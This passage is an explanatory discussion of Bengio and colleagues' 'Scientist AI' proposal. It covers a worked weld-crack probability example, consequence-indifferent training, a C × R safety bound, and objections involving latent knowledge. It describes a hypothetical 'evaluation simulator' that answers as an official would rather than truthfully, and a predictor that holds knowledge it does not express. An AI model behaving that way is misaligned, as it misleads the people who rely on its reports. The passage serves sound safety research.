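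Nobody observes the hidden variable, but the system can estimate it because it helps to explain what people wrote. Suppose one weld in ten has a crack. A welder complains about 50% of cracked welds and 5% of sound ones, while the inspector certifies 70% of cracked welds and 95% of sound ones. If there is both a complaint and a certificate, the chance of a crack is

(0.1 × 0.5 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.45.

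The chance that a second, equally lenient inspector would refuse a certificate is only 0.16. A user could ask Scientist AI for either number. An evaluation simulator would answer 0.16 to both questions.

The predictor is also meant to be indifferent to the effects of its answers, so its training must not reward it for what happens after people read a prediction, or use those results to choose between versions of it. Training on past events meets this condition, but rewarding published forecasts that can influence events does not. Later observations can be added to the dataset for a future model. When several forecasts would each come true if published, as in the bank-run example, a separate program chooses between them by rules that people can inspect.

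Bengio and colleagues claim that, with enough computation, the predictor in this design should approach the probabilities that follow from its data and starting assumptions. For hidden variables, they claim only that the predictor can determine whether such a probability lies inside or outside a given range. They define honesty as matching these probabilities without regard to consequences, so an honest prediction can still be wrong if the data are poor.

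The second claim is about safety, and takes the form of a bound:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in ten thousand. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, such as underestimating the same danger in hundreds of safety checks, and random predictors rarely make these. C should be small because training never rewards harm, so it does not select predictors for being harmful.

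The bound depends on the accuracy of these two estimates, and coordination may be easier than assumed here. A predictor that followed the single rule "answer as an official would" could make thousands of consistent errors without any plan. If training favoured that rule, C would be large. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small but have to assume a limit on it. The bound also does not cover isolated mistakes, so it gives no assurance about one buried weld.

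A more basic objection is that a hidden variable may not represent what its label describes. A variable called "the weld has a crack" could come to represent "insiders think the weld has a crack", which would explain the complaint and the certificate about equally well. This is again the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator. Bengio and colleagues expect the variable to take on the factual meaning because one fact can explain many documents from different sources, and because the system can learn what factual statements mean from measurements of other things. They present this as a premise that needs testing. They have also specified what the document-rewriting program must do, but not how to build it.

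Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to Scientist AI, and Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both papers. The papers are compatible because Friedl and colleagues' second theorem covers only training that favors neither the honest policy nor the evaluation simulator, and Scientist AI is an attempt to make training favor honesty. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully solved the problem of latent knowledge, since the predictor could hold information internally that it can't express in words. Their accuracy claim also covers only statements that are definitely true or false. "The bridge was worth the wood" would enter the data as something a resident said, and nothing guarantees that the system could work out whether the resident was right.
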